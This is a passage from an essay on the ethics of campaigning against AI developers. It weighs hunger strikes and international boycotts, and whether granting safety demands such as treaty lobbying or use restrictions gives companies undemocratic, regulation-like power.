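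A hunger strike is easier to defend when it shows how seriously the striker takes the danger but leaves the company free to judge the argument. Michaël Trazzi's strike was closer to this, since he asked for a public statement and stopped on medical advice. The case against a strike gets stronger as the demand gets larger and the striker more willing to die for it. Organisers also have a duty not to encourage vulnerable people to join.

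### People in other countries

Hussain's worry about unequal buying power is more serious across borders. 松尾 recounts Hussain's example of American Jews boycotting Mexico as a holiday destination after it voted for a 1975 United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism. Palestinians had a stake in the same dispute but too little money to put similar pressure on a government. Lechterman and colleagues argue more generally that boycotts favour consumers in rich countries, who are better organised and more valuable to companies.

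A boycott by American and European subscribers could change a model that people in Kenya or Bangladesh use. Some of those users might prefer an earlier release, perhaps because they have few doctors or teachers and hope AI can help. Others might prefer a later one, because they might be the least able to cope with a disaster. Campaigners cannot assume that either preference is universal.

Lobbying a national government does not give foreigners a say, because Congress answers to American voters. Lechterman and colleagues note that international boycotts may need less justification than domestic ones because there is no global democracy. That seems right when a company puts foreigners at risk and their own legislatures cannot control it. But campaigners in rich countries then have more reason to find out what those foreigners want, and an international agreement would give the foreigners' governments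 a formal say.

### Authority that a concession may give a company

Granting a safety demand can give a company more power. Friedman warned that executives who pursue social goals become, in effect, unelected civil servants. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes pleased many safety advocates, but it also meant that a private supplier was setting limits on military policy. A developer that restricts a model with strong hacking abilities to selected users decides who may use those abilities for defence.

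Lechterman and colleagues argue that companies sometimes have a duty to boycott, but that their boycotts can also threaten democratic debate because companies have so much concentrated power. If a few large banks and cloud providers agreed on which AI models were safe enough to buy, their agreement would work much like a regulation, but without public hearings or a right of appeal.

Campaigners can reduce this risk through what they ask for. Publishing test results or admitting outside inspectors limits a developer's discretion, while deciding for the public which uses are acceptable extends it. One of Elliot Callender's conditions, that Anthropic put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, would extend it greatly. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 80% of revenue alone would be about $54 billion a year, nearly 700 times what all AI super PACs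 spent on that year's congressional races. Even people who want the treaty might not want one company to have that much influence over who writes it.
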